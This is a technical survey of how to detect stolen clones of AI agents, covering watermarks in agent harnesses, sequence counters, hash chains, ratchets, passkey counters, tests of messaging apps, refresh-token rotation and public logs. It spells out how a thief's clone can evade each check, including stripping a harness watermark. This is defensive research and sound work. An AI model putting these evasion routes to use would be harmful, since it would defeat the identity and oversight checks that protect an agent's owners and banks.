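The experiments in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* confirm that deriving an agent's neural network from its private key does not make the agent harder to clone. In all 500 pairs of agents with different keys, the two agents behaved measurably differently. In a control pair with the same key, the difference was zero.

According to the design's security statement, the blockchain accepts no change to the agent's state without a signature from the agent's private key. But the threat analysis lists theft of that key as an accepted risk from which the agent can't recover. The design also doesn't yet extend to language models. The network in the experiment has only 416 weights, which come directly from the key and are never trained.

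The blockchain can still help reveal a clone, because it stores a digest of the agent's current state and every update has to start from that state. In one test, two updates started from the same state, and the blockchain accepted one and rejected the other. If an original and its clone both tried to update from the same state, the blockchain would likewise reject one of them. The rejected instance, which could be the original, would then have a sign that something was wrong. A clone that has fallen behind needs the inputs it missed to catch up. The basic version keeps these inputs private, but some extended versions publish them. In those versions, a thief with the key should be able to work out the agent's current state from the public record.

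### Marks hidden in the agent's code

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, studied a different kind of theft, in which someone takes an agent's harness, the prompt and tool code around the model, and sells it under a new name. Harnesses do leak. A packaging error exposed 512,000 lines of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and others had copied them within hours. The thief might then run the harness through a self-evolver, a program that has a language model rewrite the code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score better. Li and colleagues tested whether a hidden mark would survive this rewriting when the thief is unaware of it and the program is given no information about it.

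Li and colleagues put their own mark in an agent that plays ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. The agent has a table of 61 types of object and the places where each is usually found, which they estimated from 3,493 games. An apple, for instance, is almost equally likely to be on a side table, in the fridge or on a dining table. A secret key decides the order of such near-ties, and the agent searches in that order. The owner can later play the game with a suspect agent as an ordinary customer and compare where it looks first with the order set by the key. The test is positive if the owner's key fits the searches so much better than 199 other keys that chance would explain the result at most 1% of the time. Reaching that threshold takes at least 40 games.

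Li and colleagues used three self-evolvers, five language models to do the rewriting, and a second setting in which the agent repairs a customer's phone service. For the main test, they took every copy whose table file had gone through at least one accepted rewrite and ran it on 134 new ALFWorld games.

| Self-evolver | Model that rewrote the code | Copies in which the mark was detectable |
|---|---|---|
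| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama-3.3-70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |
| All | | 62 of 76 |

HarnessX, the third self-evolver, never changed the tool code. The mark disappeared with gpt-oss-120b because that model copied only a few rows of the table and replaced the rest with a comment that they were unchanged. GEPA then saved this as the new file. Older marks did worse under GEPA. KGW, a text watermark, survived in none of 12 copies. AgentMark, which watermarks an agent's behaviour, survived in 5 of 12 as released and in 9 of 12 after Li and colleagues moved its code into one file.

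False alarms were rare, with 1 in 1,400 tests on programs that had never had the mark and 5 in 1,243 tests with other owners' keys. But the good results come from one game and one kind of table. In the phone-service setting, GEPA changed the marked list in every accepted rewrite of its file, and the mark was gone from all those copies. A thief who knows the method can also easily remove the mark on purpose by reshuffling the near-ties, without making the agent measurably worse. Even a thief who doesn't know the method may remove the mark by asking for more general code, which made Qwen3.6 drop the table in 75% to 100% of its rewrites.

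An exact clone has not been rewritten, so it has the complete mark, as do the original and every authorised replica, and the test is positive for all of them. A positive result shows that an agent descends from the owner's code, which is useful when a thief runs the agent under a different name and key and there is no signature to check. An owner could perhaps give each replica its own mark to learn which one the thief had copied. Li and colleagues have not tested this, and separate marks would still not distinguish the copied replica from its clone.

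## What do sequence numbers and hash chains catch?

Numbering the orders is the easiest way to make a clone's history contradict the original's. The bank stores the highest number it has accepted and accepts a new order only if its number is higher.

### Two instances at order 100

Suppose a thief copies the payment agent's files just after order 100. Both instances now have a counter at 100, and the clone acts first.

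| Event | Bank's response | Number the bank stores |
|---|---|---|
| The clone signs order 101: pay 900 euros to the thief | Accepts and pays | 101 |
| The original signs its own order 101: pay 400 euros to Hallam Paper | Refuses and raises an alarm | 101 |

The counter has worked, in the sense that the bank now knows something is wrong. But the alarm comes only after the bank has paid the thief, and it falls on the original. (How to find out which instance is genuine is a separate problem.)

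If the original acts first, the bank refuses the clone's order 101. The thief can then sign the same payment again as order 102, which the bank accepts. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) makes this point about website logins, where an attacker whose login fails can raise the counter and try again. An honest user who gets the same refusal will probably assume it is a glitch and try again too. The bank has to freeze the account at the first refusal because it may not get another clear warning before it pays.

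The thief could also jump ahead and sign order 500. The bank will accept it, but this doesn't hide the clone, since the bank will then refuse the original's next order. If the clone signs the highest number the counter can hold, the bank will refuse all the original's later orders, because none can have a higher number. A bank can prevent this by questioning large jumps.

The counter can miss the clone entirely if the original uses one counter for everyone it deals with. Say the clone sends order 101 to one bank while the original sends orders 101 to 149 to others. When the original returns to the first bank with order 150, the bank accepts it because 150 is higher than 101 and gaps are normal when one counter covers several banks. A thief who wanted only one payment has it by then and can stop without being detected. If the clone sends order 102 after the original returns, the bank will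 flag it because the number is lower than 150.

A separate counter for each bank would catch this clone, because the original's next order for the first bank would also be number 101. With separate counters, though, two banks can't expose a clone by comparing their counts.

### Checking the history as well as the number

A hash chain removes the need to choose. The agent keeps one series for all its orders, and each order carries a digest that depends on every order before it. If $d_i$ is the digest of order $i$ and $H$ is a hash function, the agent computes

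$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, d_i)$$

and signs $h_i$ together with the order. Changing one old order changes every later value of $h$.

When the original returns with order 150, it attaches the digests of the orders it has signed since order 100. The bank starts from the chain value it stored with the last order it accepted, the clone's order 101, and adds the original's digests for orders 102 to 150. The original signed a different order 101, so the result doesn't match the $h_{150}$ it signed, and the bank raises an alarm.

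As a toy example, let $H(a, b) = 3a + b \bmod 100$ and $h_{100} = 20$. Suppose the original sends its own order 101 to another bank, then returns with order 102. The clone's order 101 has digest 7, the original's has digest 4, and order 102 has digest 9.

The bank stored, from the clone: $3 \times 20 + 7 = 67$.

The original signs: $3 \times 20 + 4 = 64$, then $3 \times 64 + 9 = 201$, which leaves 1.

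The bank computes: $3 \times 67 + 9 = 210$, which leaves 10.

The bank expected 10 and received 1. A real hash function makes it practically impossible to find a different history that gives the same hash. The 49 digests for orders 101 to 149 take up only 1,568 bytes, at the usual 32 bytes each. The other orders stay private as long as each contains a random value. Otherwise the bank could guess an order's likely text, compute its digest and compare it with the one it received.

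A hash chain also stops a clone that has fallen behind. Once the original has sent the bank order 101, the clone can't pass the check by choosing a higher number, because its history must include order 101, which it doesn't have. A thief who can read the original's files or messages could still obtain that order and add it. If the two histories conflict, the last entry they share shows roughly when the agent was copied, so the firm knows which orders to examine.

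Milner and colleagues compare the two methods using two partners, Alice and Bob. If the partners only number their messages, an attacker with both their keys can talk to Bob as Alice, then talk to Alice as Bob until her counter catches up, and leave no trace. Counters record only how many messages each side has exchanged, so they match again even though the messages were different. With a hash chain, the attacker can't undo what the false conversation added to Bob's record, and the next genuine message exposes the mismatch. But Alice can't tell from the mismatch whose key the attacker has stolen, since a thief with either key could have caused it.

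All this depends on the verifier comparing the new history with the last order it accepted. In *Your AI Agent Has Amnesia. Here's the Cryptographic Fix*, Glaz proposes a hash chain for AI agents in which every session begins with a signed certificate that refers to the previous one. To check an agent, a verifier confirms that the signatures are valid, the digests match and the numbers rise. This stops someone without the key from silently replacing the agent, but Glaz's claim that it leaves "no silent substitution possible" is not true of a clone. A clone has both the key and the latest certificate, which are all that the software needs to create the next one. The clone and the original can therefore each extend the chain, and both versions pass the check. The clone also inherits the trust level that the agent has earned through its number of sessions. It could even replace the key with a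 new one, which counts as a sign of good security practice under Glaz's scheme. The code Glaz shows for checking a chain takes only the list of certificates, so the verifier would have to add the comparison with its own record.

### How long the clone stays unnoticed

If the clone acts first, the bank learns of it when the original next makes contact. Suppose the original contacts the bank at random times, on average $r$ times a day. Divide a period of $T$ days into $n$ short intervals. The original makes contact in any one of them with probability $rT/n$, so the chance that it makes none at all is $(1 - rT/n)^n$. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

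$$\Pr(\text{clone unnoticed for longer than } T) = e^{-rT}.$$

The delay is measured from the clone's first accepted order and averages $1/r$. At one contact a day, the average is one day and the chance of a delay longer than three days is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

| The original contacts the bank | Average delay | Chance of more than three days |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 hour | Practically none |
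| Once a day | 1 day | 5% |
| Once a week | 7 days | 65% |
| Once every 30 days | 30 days | 90% |

A clone that sends $c$ orders a day gets about $1 + c/r$ of them accepted before the alarm, where $r$ is the number of times a day the original makes contact. If the clone sends one order an hour and the original makes contact once a day, about 25 orders are accepted.

The formula assumes that the original keeps running, returns to the same bank, and exposes the conflict each time it returns. If several banks share one counter, a return might not expose the conflict. The formula also assumes that the thief doesn't block the original's messages or write the clone's orders into the original's memory, and that the bank keeps its records intact. If the bank restores a backup made before the clone's order 101, it loses the evidence.

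The weakest assumption is that contact happens at random and at a constant rate, and data on door cards show how wrong it can be. Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues studied RFID tags, the small radio chips in access cards and product labels, in *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (2009). In their system, a central computer writes a new random number to the tag at every scan and expects that number at the next one. If someone clones a tag, whichever of the two is scanned second sets off the alarm, as with the numbered orders. The system misses the clone if the real tag is never scanned again.

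Lehtonen and colleagues took their timings from a public record of card use in a building. After a scan, the same card returned within 2 hours in 41% of cases, within 24 hours in 72%, and at some point in 99.15%. The rate of return isn't constant, because people go in and out several times in a morning and then go home. With a constant rate fitted to the 2-hour figure, the formula would give about a 0.2% chance of a delay longer than a day, but the actual figure was 28%.

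Agents that pay bills are likely to be just as irregular. Suppose the firm's agent sends 30 orders on the last day of each month and none in between. It still averages one order a day, but a clone that starts at a random moment has about 15 days before the original sends its next order. The copied memory probably includes the payment schedule, so a thief could start the clone the day after a batch and have almost the whole month.

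The firm can limit the delay to an hour, as long as messages get through, by having the agent send the bank a signed, numbered message every hour, even when there is nothing to pay. Lehtonen and colleagues recommend marking tags that have left the system. Similarly, a firm that retires its agent should tell the bank to accept no more orders from it.

### The signature counter in website logins

Web logins have used the same idea on a large scale, with discouraging results. WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, lets people log in to a website with a key pair instead of a password. An authenticator, such as a USB security key, a phone or a program, holds the private key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published Level 3 of the standard as a finished Recommendation on 25 August 2026, and the first draft of Level 4, *Web Authentication* (2026), on 15 September.

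Under the W3C draft, authenticators should keep a signature counter, either one for each credential or one for the whole device, and raise it at every login. The website stores the latest value and checks that the next one is higher. It skips the check if both values are zero, because an authenticator without a counter always sends zero. If the new value fails the check, W3C calls this "a signal, but not proof" that someone has cloned the authenticator. The cause may be two copies of the key in use, a faulty authenticator, or a website that processed two logins in the wrong order. The failed check also doesn't show whether the current login came from the original or the clone.

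W3C tells the website to include the signal in its risk assessment, but lets it decide whether to refuse the login and whether to store the new value. Storing a lower value can be a mistake. In a comment to the standard's working group, Firstyear (2021) warned about counters that go backwards, especially if someone has set the counter to zero. Under the current rule, a website that accepted a zero from a clone and stored it would skip the check the next time the clone sent zero. It would also accept the original afterwards, because any positive number is higher than zero.

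ImperialViolet argues that websites using the counter should respond more strictly to a mismatch by locking the account, investigating, and at least having the user replace the security key. The websites it describes as checking the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and it reports no known case of a counter catching an attack. This is one expert's experience, not a survey, and undetected attacks would leave little to report. Private keys are also very hard to extract from the hardware involved, so there may have been few clones to catch. An agent's key is often stored in an ordinary file, and W3C considers clone detection more important for authenticators with weak protection.

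Synchronised passkeys have since made the counter rarer. ImperialViolet explains that they never have counters because a phone and a laptop that share a passkey would have to agree on the next number before every login. Miller (2026), in a comment to the working group, says that synchronised passkeys are the majority and that their counter is "almost always `0`". Kreichgauer (2026) adds that the counter also stays at zero on some authenticators that don't synchronise. Two markers in the signed data still show a website whether the key may exist on several devices and whether it is currently backed up. These markers describe permitted copies and don't reveal a stolen one.

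Not everyone thinks this trade is reasonable. The blog post *Passkey has a theft detection feature* praises the counter as a clever way to detect secret copies, and its full title blames Apple, Google and Microsoft for breaking it. But a counter can't reveal a stolen copy if permitted copies trigger the same alarm, and owners who run several replicas of an agent will have the same problem.

### Alarms without a clone

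An agent restored from an old backup reuses order numbers, so the bank refuses its next order. To test how websites respond to clones, Miller suggests setting a simulated authenticator's counter to 10, logging in with 11, setting it back to 10 and logging in with 11 again. Legitimately restoring a backup produces the same sequence of counter values.

The bank could tell a restored agent which number to use next, but a clone could ask for the same help. The agent could also skip 1,000 numbers after every restore. That would work with a simple counter but not with a hash chain, because the restored history would still lack the orders signed since the backup. It is safer for the owner to report the restore to the bank through a channel that doesn't rely on the agent's key, and for the bank to send the agent the missing orders. The agent then also learns which payments it has already made.

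If the agent sends order 101 and the bank accepts it but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may send the same order again. The bank can recognise the repeat, confirm it a second time and pay only once. A repeated number is a retry if the text is the same and a conflict if the text is different. The bank should compare the texts, not the signatures, because some signing methods produce a different signature each time they sign the same text.

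Since a language model may word a repeated order differently, the software around it should save the signed order before sending it, and resend the saved copy if no reply arrives. It should also increment the counter before sending the order rather than after confirmation. Otherwise the agent may reuse a sequence number, such as 101, for a different order.

If an agent sends orders 101 and 102 at almost the same time, 102 may arrive first, and the bank will refuse 101. The bank could accept late numbers that it hasn't seen yet, but a clone could use those numbers too. For payments, it is simpler for the agent to wait for each confirmation before sending the next order.

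**Authorised replicas.** Two replicas that share a key and start at 100 will both sign an order 101, just as an original and its clone would. They could fetch each number from a common counter, but then neither could sign while the counter was unavailable. It is better to give each replica its own key and series of numbers. The bank can then treat a repeated number within one series as a conflict, and the owner knows which replica's files to investigate.

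If owners don't take these precautions, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each restore an outdated backup once a year, and a thief clones one of their agents that year. The bank gets about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. Its staff would soon treat alarms as glitches, as the websites did.

Lehtonen and colleagues compared their method, which changes a number stored on the card, with Deckard, a system that looks for statistically unusual card use. Deckard detected 76% of simulated clones but raised an alarm for 8% of genuine use. If clones make up 1% of all scans, a card that sets off Deckard's alarm has only an 8.4% chance of being a clone. With the changing number, the chance is 50%, because every alarm involves one real card and one clone, and either may set it off. That figure assumes that failed updates never cause an alarm, so the card reader confirms to the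 central computer that it has written the new number to the card.

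## Does changing the secret after every use expose a copy?

Lehtonen and colleagues' system writes a new secret, a random number, to a card at every scan, so a cloned card holds a valid number only until someone scans the real one. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use a more elaborate version called a ratchet, in which two parties keep replacing their shared secret so that old copies stop working. They never send the new secret itself, so a thief can't learn it by listening to the network.

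### How a ratchet locks out a clone

Suppose the payment agent has its signing key and also shares a secret, the root key, with the bank. They renew the root key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side draws a private number, sends the other a public number computed from it, and combines its private number with the public number it receives. Both sides get the same result, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public numbers. The toy version below uses powers of 5, mod 23. In practice, the private numbers are far too large to find by trial.

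1. The agent's private number is 6, and it has already sent the bank the public number $5^6 \bmod 23 = 8$.
2. A thief copies the agent's complete state, including the root key and the 6.
3. The bank draws 13 and sends $5^{13} \bmod 23 = 21$ with its next message. The bank computes $8^{13} \bmod 23 = 18$, the agent computes $21^6 \bmod 23 = 18$, and both mix 18 into the root key. If the clone sees the bank's message, it can do the same, because it also has the 6.
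4. The agent replaces its 6 with a new private number, 3, and sends $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$ with its next order. The agent computes $21^3 \bmod 23 = 15$, the bank computes $10^{13} \bmod 23 = 15$, and both mix in 15.
5. The clone may have seen the 21 and the 10, but it needs the 3 or the 13 to get 15. Its own 6 only gives 18 again.

"Mixing" means putting the old root key and the new number through a one-way function. After one full exchange, the clone's root key is out of date, even though the thief took everything the agent had. This kind of recovery after a theft is called post-compromise security.

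Signal's version is the double ratchet, which *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. Its second ratchet covers several messages in a row from the same side. It derives each message's key from a chain key, then replaces the chain key with a digest-like value computed from it. Someone who steals the current chain key can't use it to read old messages. But this ratchet adds no new randomness, so a clone can compute every later key in the chain, and only the Diffie-Hellman ratchet can lock it out.

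Changing the secret after every use doesn't help a bank that checks only signatures, because the clone's signature is still valid. The bank also has to require the agent to include a checksum with each order, computed with the current shared secret. The signature remains useful as evidence for third parties, since the bank also knows the secret and could have made the checksum itself.

### When the clone acts first

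A clone that stays passive during the exchange loses its access without anyone noticing it. If it later sends an order, the bank receives a message with the right signature and an outdated secret, which is a sign of copying.

The clone can also take part in the renewal before the original does. It draws its own private number and sends the public number to the bank, and the two renew the root key. The original then has an outdated secret, so the bank rejects its next order, just as it would reject a second order 101.

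If the bank assumes the failure is a technical fault and lets the sender start a new session with the long-term key, either instance can reconnect.

### Ten messaging apps and a cloned phone

Cremers and colleagues tested whether real apps keep a clone out. They ran most of the apps on emulated Android phones, and Wire and Wickr on virtual Windows computers, so they could clone a victim's device by duplicating the whole machine.

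1. The victim and a partner exchanged five messages each way.
2. The researchers disconnected the victim's device and cloned it.
3. The original went back online and exchanged five more messages each way with the partner, while the clone stayed off. This gave a ratchet ample opportunity to lock the clone out.
4. The original went offline. The clone came online, had 30 seconds to collect any waiting messages, and tried to continue the conversation.

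Signal, WhatsApp, Facebook's Secret Conversations and Skype's Private Conversations all used Signal's software library. Viber and Wire had written their own versions of Signal's protocol. The other four apps used different protocols. Two of these, Threema and Telegram X, did not attempt post-compromise security and served as a comparison.

| App | Messages from step 3 that the clone obtained | Could the clone continue as the victim? |
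|---|---|---|
| Signal | None | No, the recipient saw "Bad encrypted message" |
| WhatsApp | None | Yes, without any warning |
| Facebook Secret Conversations | All five sent to the victim | Yes, without any warning |
| Skype Private Conversations | The first one sent to the victim | No, both sides saw that the conversation had ended |
| Viber | None | Yes, without any warning |
| Wire | The first two sent to the victim | No, the recipient saw an error and a link to reset the session |
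| Wickr | All five sent to the victim | Yes, without any warning |
| Olvid | None | It could receive messages, but the partner did not get its replies |
| Threema | None | Yes, without any warning |
| Telegram X | All ten | Yes, without any warning |

In six of the ten apps, the clone could impersonate its victim without either side seeing anything unusual. Three of those six, including WhatsApp, used the double ratchet. On WhatsApp, the ratchet kept the clone from reading the messages it had missed, but the app then let the clone rejoin the conversation.

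Cremers and colleagues suspect that the apps repair broken sessions automatically so that honest users can keep talking. The developers of one popular app, unnamed in the paper, confirmed this for their own product. Facebook's app probably restarted the session and encrypted the old messages again for the clone, which would explain how the clone obtained them. Wickr's parties hand out several public numbers in advance, so its clone may already have held the matching private numbers for incoming messages.

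The app versions are now about six years old, and the researchers used each clone only through the app's normal screens. The second limit matters for Threema's good score in the middle column, because Threema had no ratchet to lock the clone out. A thief who extracted the keys from the app and recorded the network traffic might have read more. The same limit makes the other apps' failures more serious, because the attack took no skill beyond copying a machine.

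### A fix that tolerates some lost state

Developers told Cremers and colleagues that honest users fall out of sync for two main reasons. Some lose a phone or reinstall the app, which wipes all the session secrets. Others have a device, mostly older hardware, that sends a message but fails to save its new state, so it reuses the same key for the next message. A clone can pretend to have had either problem.

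Cremers and colleagues propose adding two things to each message. One is a counter. The other is a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only holders of a shared secret can compute. The secret for the MAC is the epoch key, a digest of the root key with which the session began. The receiver concludes that someone has cloned its partner if either check fails:

- the MAC must match the receiver's epoch key
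- the counter must be at least as high as the last one the receiver accepted.

An equal counter is allowed because a device that failed to save its state will repeat one. The MAC handles restarts, which reset the counters to zero. Suppose the clone claims to have lost everything and opens a new session with the bank. The original, unaware of this, sends order 101 in the old session. The counter alone would not reveal the clone, because 101 is higher than any counter in the new session. But the original computes its MAC with the old epoch key, so the check fails and the bank learns of the clone. The counter and MAC together add only 36 bytes to each message.

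They proved with Tamarin, the program that Milner and colleagues also used, that whenever an honest party raises this alarm, someone has cloned its partner. The proof assumes that messages arrive complete and in order, and that the clone behaves like a normal user of the app. It also covers only the two kinds of lost state above, so restoring an agent from a backup made three messages ago would still set off a false alarm. The owner could avoid this by deleting the restored session secrets and starting a new session, which the proof allows.

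Some clones still escape detection. If the original loses its state and starts a new session, the clone may have used the old session in the meantime without leaving a contradiction. A clone that acts immediately after the copying can also look like a device that keeps failing to save its state. Cremers and colleagues consider both cases unrealistic for a simple thief, who would have to either guess when the victim's device will lose its state or cause the loss themselves. Causing the loss may be easier with AI agents, since a malformed receipt was enough to force a restore in Zheng and colleagues' test.

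### Why Signal lets a clone start again

Signal had blocked the clone's messages in 2020, but *Formal Analysis of Session-Handling in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Jacomme and Naska, 2023) reports practical scenarios in which a clone defeated Signal's post-compromise security. The weakness was in Sesame, the part of Signal that manages sessions, and not in the double ratchet.

A conversation between two users may consist of several sessions, each with its own ratchet. Sesame keeps a list of sessions for each of the partner's devices and uses one at a time. If a message arrives in an older session, Sesame makes that session active again. Signal stores up to 40 sessions between two users, and anyone with a user's long-term secrets can open another. So even if the original and its partner have locked the clone out of every existing session, the clone can still start a new one.

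Cremers and colleagues also built a formal model in which Tamarin found the same weakness, and they proposed two mechanisms with proven guarantees. Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024) report in *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* that Signal still allowed new sessions of this kind as of November 2024. They call this a deliberate design choice to let people who lose part of their state keep communicating.

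The paper also proves that no protocol can avoid the problem completely. The proof separates a user's fixed identity, such as the long-term key, from the session secrets that change with every exchange.

1. An honest user restores an old backup. The user now has the long-term key and outdated session secrets.
2. A clone that the ratchet has locked out also has the long-term key and outdated session secrets.
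3. The partner can't tell the two apart, for the same reason that it can't tell a fresh copy from the original. If the system lets the honest user resume with what is left, it lets the clone resume as well.

Any system that recovers automatically from lost session secrets therefore does not provide full post-compromise security for the whole conversation. Designers can still choose how much of that security to give up. Storing more sessions helps more honest users recover but gives a clone more old sessions to try. Cremers and colleagues describe a session policy that protects users better than the deployed apps do.

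The choice is easier for a bank with one payment agent per customer than for a messaging app with billions of users. The bank can refuse to start a new session based on the agent's key alone and call the firm instead. That works if the agent rarely loses its state. A firm that restores checkpoints every day would get a call every day, and would soon approve new sessions without checking.

### Detection through the server

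Signal users can compare a code in person to check that no one is intercepting their messages. The code depends on their long-term keys, so a clone has the same code. Teng and Rasmussen (2024), in *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned*, propose an automatic check that uses the messaging server, which already relays every message.

The server and each user's device keep a running digest of the public numbers that the user has sent and received. When the user is about to send the first message of a new turn, the device draws a fresh pair of numbers and sends the public one to the server. Both update the digest:

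$$H_{\text{new}} = \text{hash}(H_{\text{old}}, \text{new public number}).$$

The server signs its digest together with a random challenge. The device checks that the signed digest matches its own, then signs the message with its new private number. If a clone has sent such a message since it was copied, the server's digest includes a number that is missing from the original device's digest, so the original discovers the conflict the next time it starts a turn. A clone that sends no messages avoids detection but loses access because the ratchet changes the secret.

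A single digest covers all of a user's conversations, so the original can discover a clone that has written only to strangers. Methods that keep a separate record for each partner can miss such a clone. Teng and Rasmussen also allow for an attacker who controls the network and uses the stolen keys directly. This attacker is stronger than the clones studied by Cremers and colleagues.

The researchers measured the added delay by running 55,000 pairs of simulated users with one server on a single computer. On average, sending or fetching a message took a user between 2.6 and 14.9 milliseconds longer, and handling a sent message took the server at most 16.6 milliseconds longer. These figures leave out network delay, which will often be larger, since the device now has to wait for the server's signed answer before it can send.

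Everyone also has to trust the server to keep the digests honestly and to end the connection after a mismatch, although the server never sees the text of a message. The security arguments are informal sketches and assume that the attacker is absent while a user registers. They don't establish what happens if a clone with the stolen login registers the user's device again. Restoring a device from a backup would also set off the alarm.

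### What it costs to detect a clone at once

Most of these methods add a lot of overhead if messages can get lost or arrive out of order. *On Active Attack Detection in Messaging with Immediate Decryption* (Barooti, Collins and colleagues, 2023) studies apps like Signal that let the receiver read each message as soon as it arrives, even if earlier ones are missing.

Suppose we want the bank to detect a forged order as soon as it receives any later order from the original. If the bank has orders 101 and 103 but not 102, it can't check a single digest of all three. The original doesn't know which orders arrived, so it has to supply information about each one separately. Barooti and colleagues prove that in every scheme with this guarantee, message size must grow in proportion to the number of messages already sent.

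The proof uses the detection scheme to compress a long series of messages, keeping only the last encrypted message and the random numbers used to encrypt the series. To recover the texts, a decoder gives the last message to the receiver, then tries every possible text for the first message. The receiver rejects wrong guesses as forgeries, so the guess it accepts must be right. The decoder does the same for each later message until it has recovered the whole series. Since no method can compress arbitrary texts into almost no space, the last message must contain information about all the others.

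Detection takes less data if the original spots the forgery from the bank's next reply. The bank lists the numbers of the orders it has received and adds one digest of their contents. The original recomputes the digest from its own copies, and a mismatch means the bank has accepted an order the original never sent. The original can then warn the bank in one more message, unless the attacker blocks it. If a digest takes 32 bytes and an order number 8, the reply after 10,000 orders carries about 80 kilobytes of this data, compared with about 400 for immediate detection by the bank. Barooti and colleagues also describe ways to shorten the data considerably when both sides send messages about equally often.

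A payment agent that waits for each confirmation before sending its next order avoids most of this overhead, because its orders arrive in sequence and one hash-chain value covers the whole history.

### Rotating refresh tokens

Many web services replace a login secret after each use. Under OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act on a person's account, an agent may hold a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new access token. With refresh-token rotation, the service also issues a new refresh token at each exchange and records which tokens came from the same approval.

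Suppose a thief copies the agent while it holds refresh token 7. The clone exchanges that token for token 8. When the original presents token 7, the service receives a token that has already been used. It has no way to distinguish the original from the clone, so it cancels the whole family of tokens, including the clone's token 8. Neither instance can renew its access until the user logs in and approves the agent again. If the original never tries to renew its access, the clone can keep exchanging tokens.

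A lost reply can also trigger the cancellation, because the original then tries token 7 again. Some services therefore accept a used token for a short grace period, but a clone can also use it during that time.

Some agents also have to prove they hold a long-term key when they exchange a token, but an exact clone has that key too. Cancelling the token family still works against the clone if the new approval requires the user's password or phone, neither of which is normally copied with the agent. It doesn't work if the agent acts on its own behalf rather than a user's, because OAuth lets such an agent obtain access tokens directly with its long-term key, and a clone can do the same any number of times.

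### SAIP's rolling keys

Jovancevic (2026), in *SAIP*, proposes changing keys for software agents specifically. SAIP stands for Signed Agent Identity Protocol. Like Beyer's drafts, it is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and version 08 expires in October 2026. The agent signs each request with a new rolling key and then destroys that key:

$$\text{RollingKey}_{n+1} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(\text{MasterKey}, \; \text{InstanceID} \,\|\, \text{Seq}_n).$$

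HMAC-SHA256 is a hash function that also takes a secret key, and $\|$ joins the agent's identifier and the sequence number. Jovancevic's claim that a stolen key works for only one request is true if the thief gets just a rolling key. A clone with the master key can compute every past and future rolling key, because the other inputs are the identifier and a counter. A Diffie-Hellman ratchet would lock the clone out by adding fresh randomness, but SAIP adds none here.

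The sequence numbers can still reveal a conflict, but a clone that has fallen behind can catch up easily. By default the server accepts any of the next five numbers, so the clone can try every fifth number until one works. The draft's header also has no field for the sequence number, so it is unclear how a server would know which rolling key to check.

An agent that has lost its place in the sequence of secrets can ask a registration entity, an organisation that keeps the registry of keys, for a new starting point. It must sign the request with the old master key, while evidence from its hardware is recommended but not required. A clone can therefore make the same request. If it succeeds, the original's sequence becomes permanently invalid. The entity must notify the agent's vendor of each request, so an attentive vendor could discover the clone.

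SAIP's second mode does use fresh randomness. The agent generates a new key pair for each request and certifies it with the master key. But the server doesn't mix the new key into a shared secret or require it for the next request, so a clone can generate and certify its own pairs indefinitely. The draft's deployment guide for this mode forbids production use of any master key that can be exported from the hardware that generated it. Without hardware that prevents export, the changing keys give no protection against an exact clone.

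## What do witnesses and public logs add?

A hash chain doesn't help if the original and the clone deal with different banks that never compare their records. A witness gives both banks a common record to check against.

Some witnesses check that whoever keeps a public log doesn't rewrite it, while others refuse to countersign a second version of the same event.

### A public log for each agent

*The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) describes a public log for AI agents, with witnesses that check the log's keeper. The current version, published on 12 August 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement. The project reports that its own registry, the service that keeps the logs, has more than 600 agents.

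Each agent registers a public key and gets its own log, a hash chain of entries called events. An event can be a new key, a statement about another agent, or a seal, which is a digest of something stored elsewhere, usually the agent's memory. Suppose the payment agent also seals each order.

The registry could still change an old event and recompute all the later digests. To prevent this, it publishes a signed checkpoint every five minutes that states the time, the number of events, and one digest that covers them all. It computes this digest with a Merkle tree, which hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left.

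This example uses the toy hash function from earlier, $H(a, b) = 3a + b \bmod 100$, and four events with digests 7, 4, 9 and 2.

First pair: $3 \times 7 + 4 = 25$.

Second pair: $3 \times 9 + 2 = 29$.

Root: $3 \times 25 + 29 = 104$, which leaves 4.

To prove that the third event is in the log, the registry sends the bank only the numbers 2 and 25. The bank computes $3 \times 9 + 2 = 29$, then $3 \times 25 + 29$, which leaves a remainder of 4. It compares this remainder with the signed root. For a log of a million events, such an inclusion proof needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

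When the log grows to eight events, the four new ones combine to 78, and the new root is $3 \times 4 + 78 = 90$. A witness that stored the old root, 4, needs only the 78 to check that the longer log begins with the same four events. The 78 is the consistency proof. If the registry had changed the second event from 4 to 6, the first four events would combine to 10. With a real hash function, the registry could not then find a proof connecting the old root to the new one.

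Each witness repeats the same steps:

1. It fetches the latest checkpoint.
2. It checks the registry's signature.
3. It checks a consistency proof against the last root it saw itself.
4. It countersigns the log's name, the number of events and the root.
5. It publishes the countersignature somewhere the registry can't write.

The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate for the site, but they don't stop a thief from obtaining one.

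### A clone's events in a consistent log

The witnesses check the registry's conduct, but a clone can add events without the registry doing anything wrong. Suppose the clone seals order 101, and an hour later the original seals a different order 101. The registry adds both, each linked to the event before it. The consistency proof succeeds and the witnesses countersign.

The chain doesn't expose the conflict either. In the 1F916 Protocol Project's seal format, the agent signs its name, a label and the digest of the content, but nothing about the previous event, so the two instances can take turns adding events without breaking the chain. Outsiders see only digests, so they can't tell that both orders are numbered 101.

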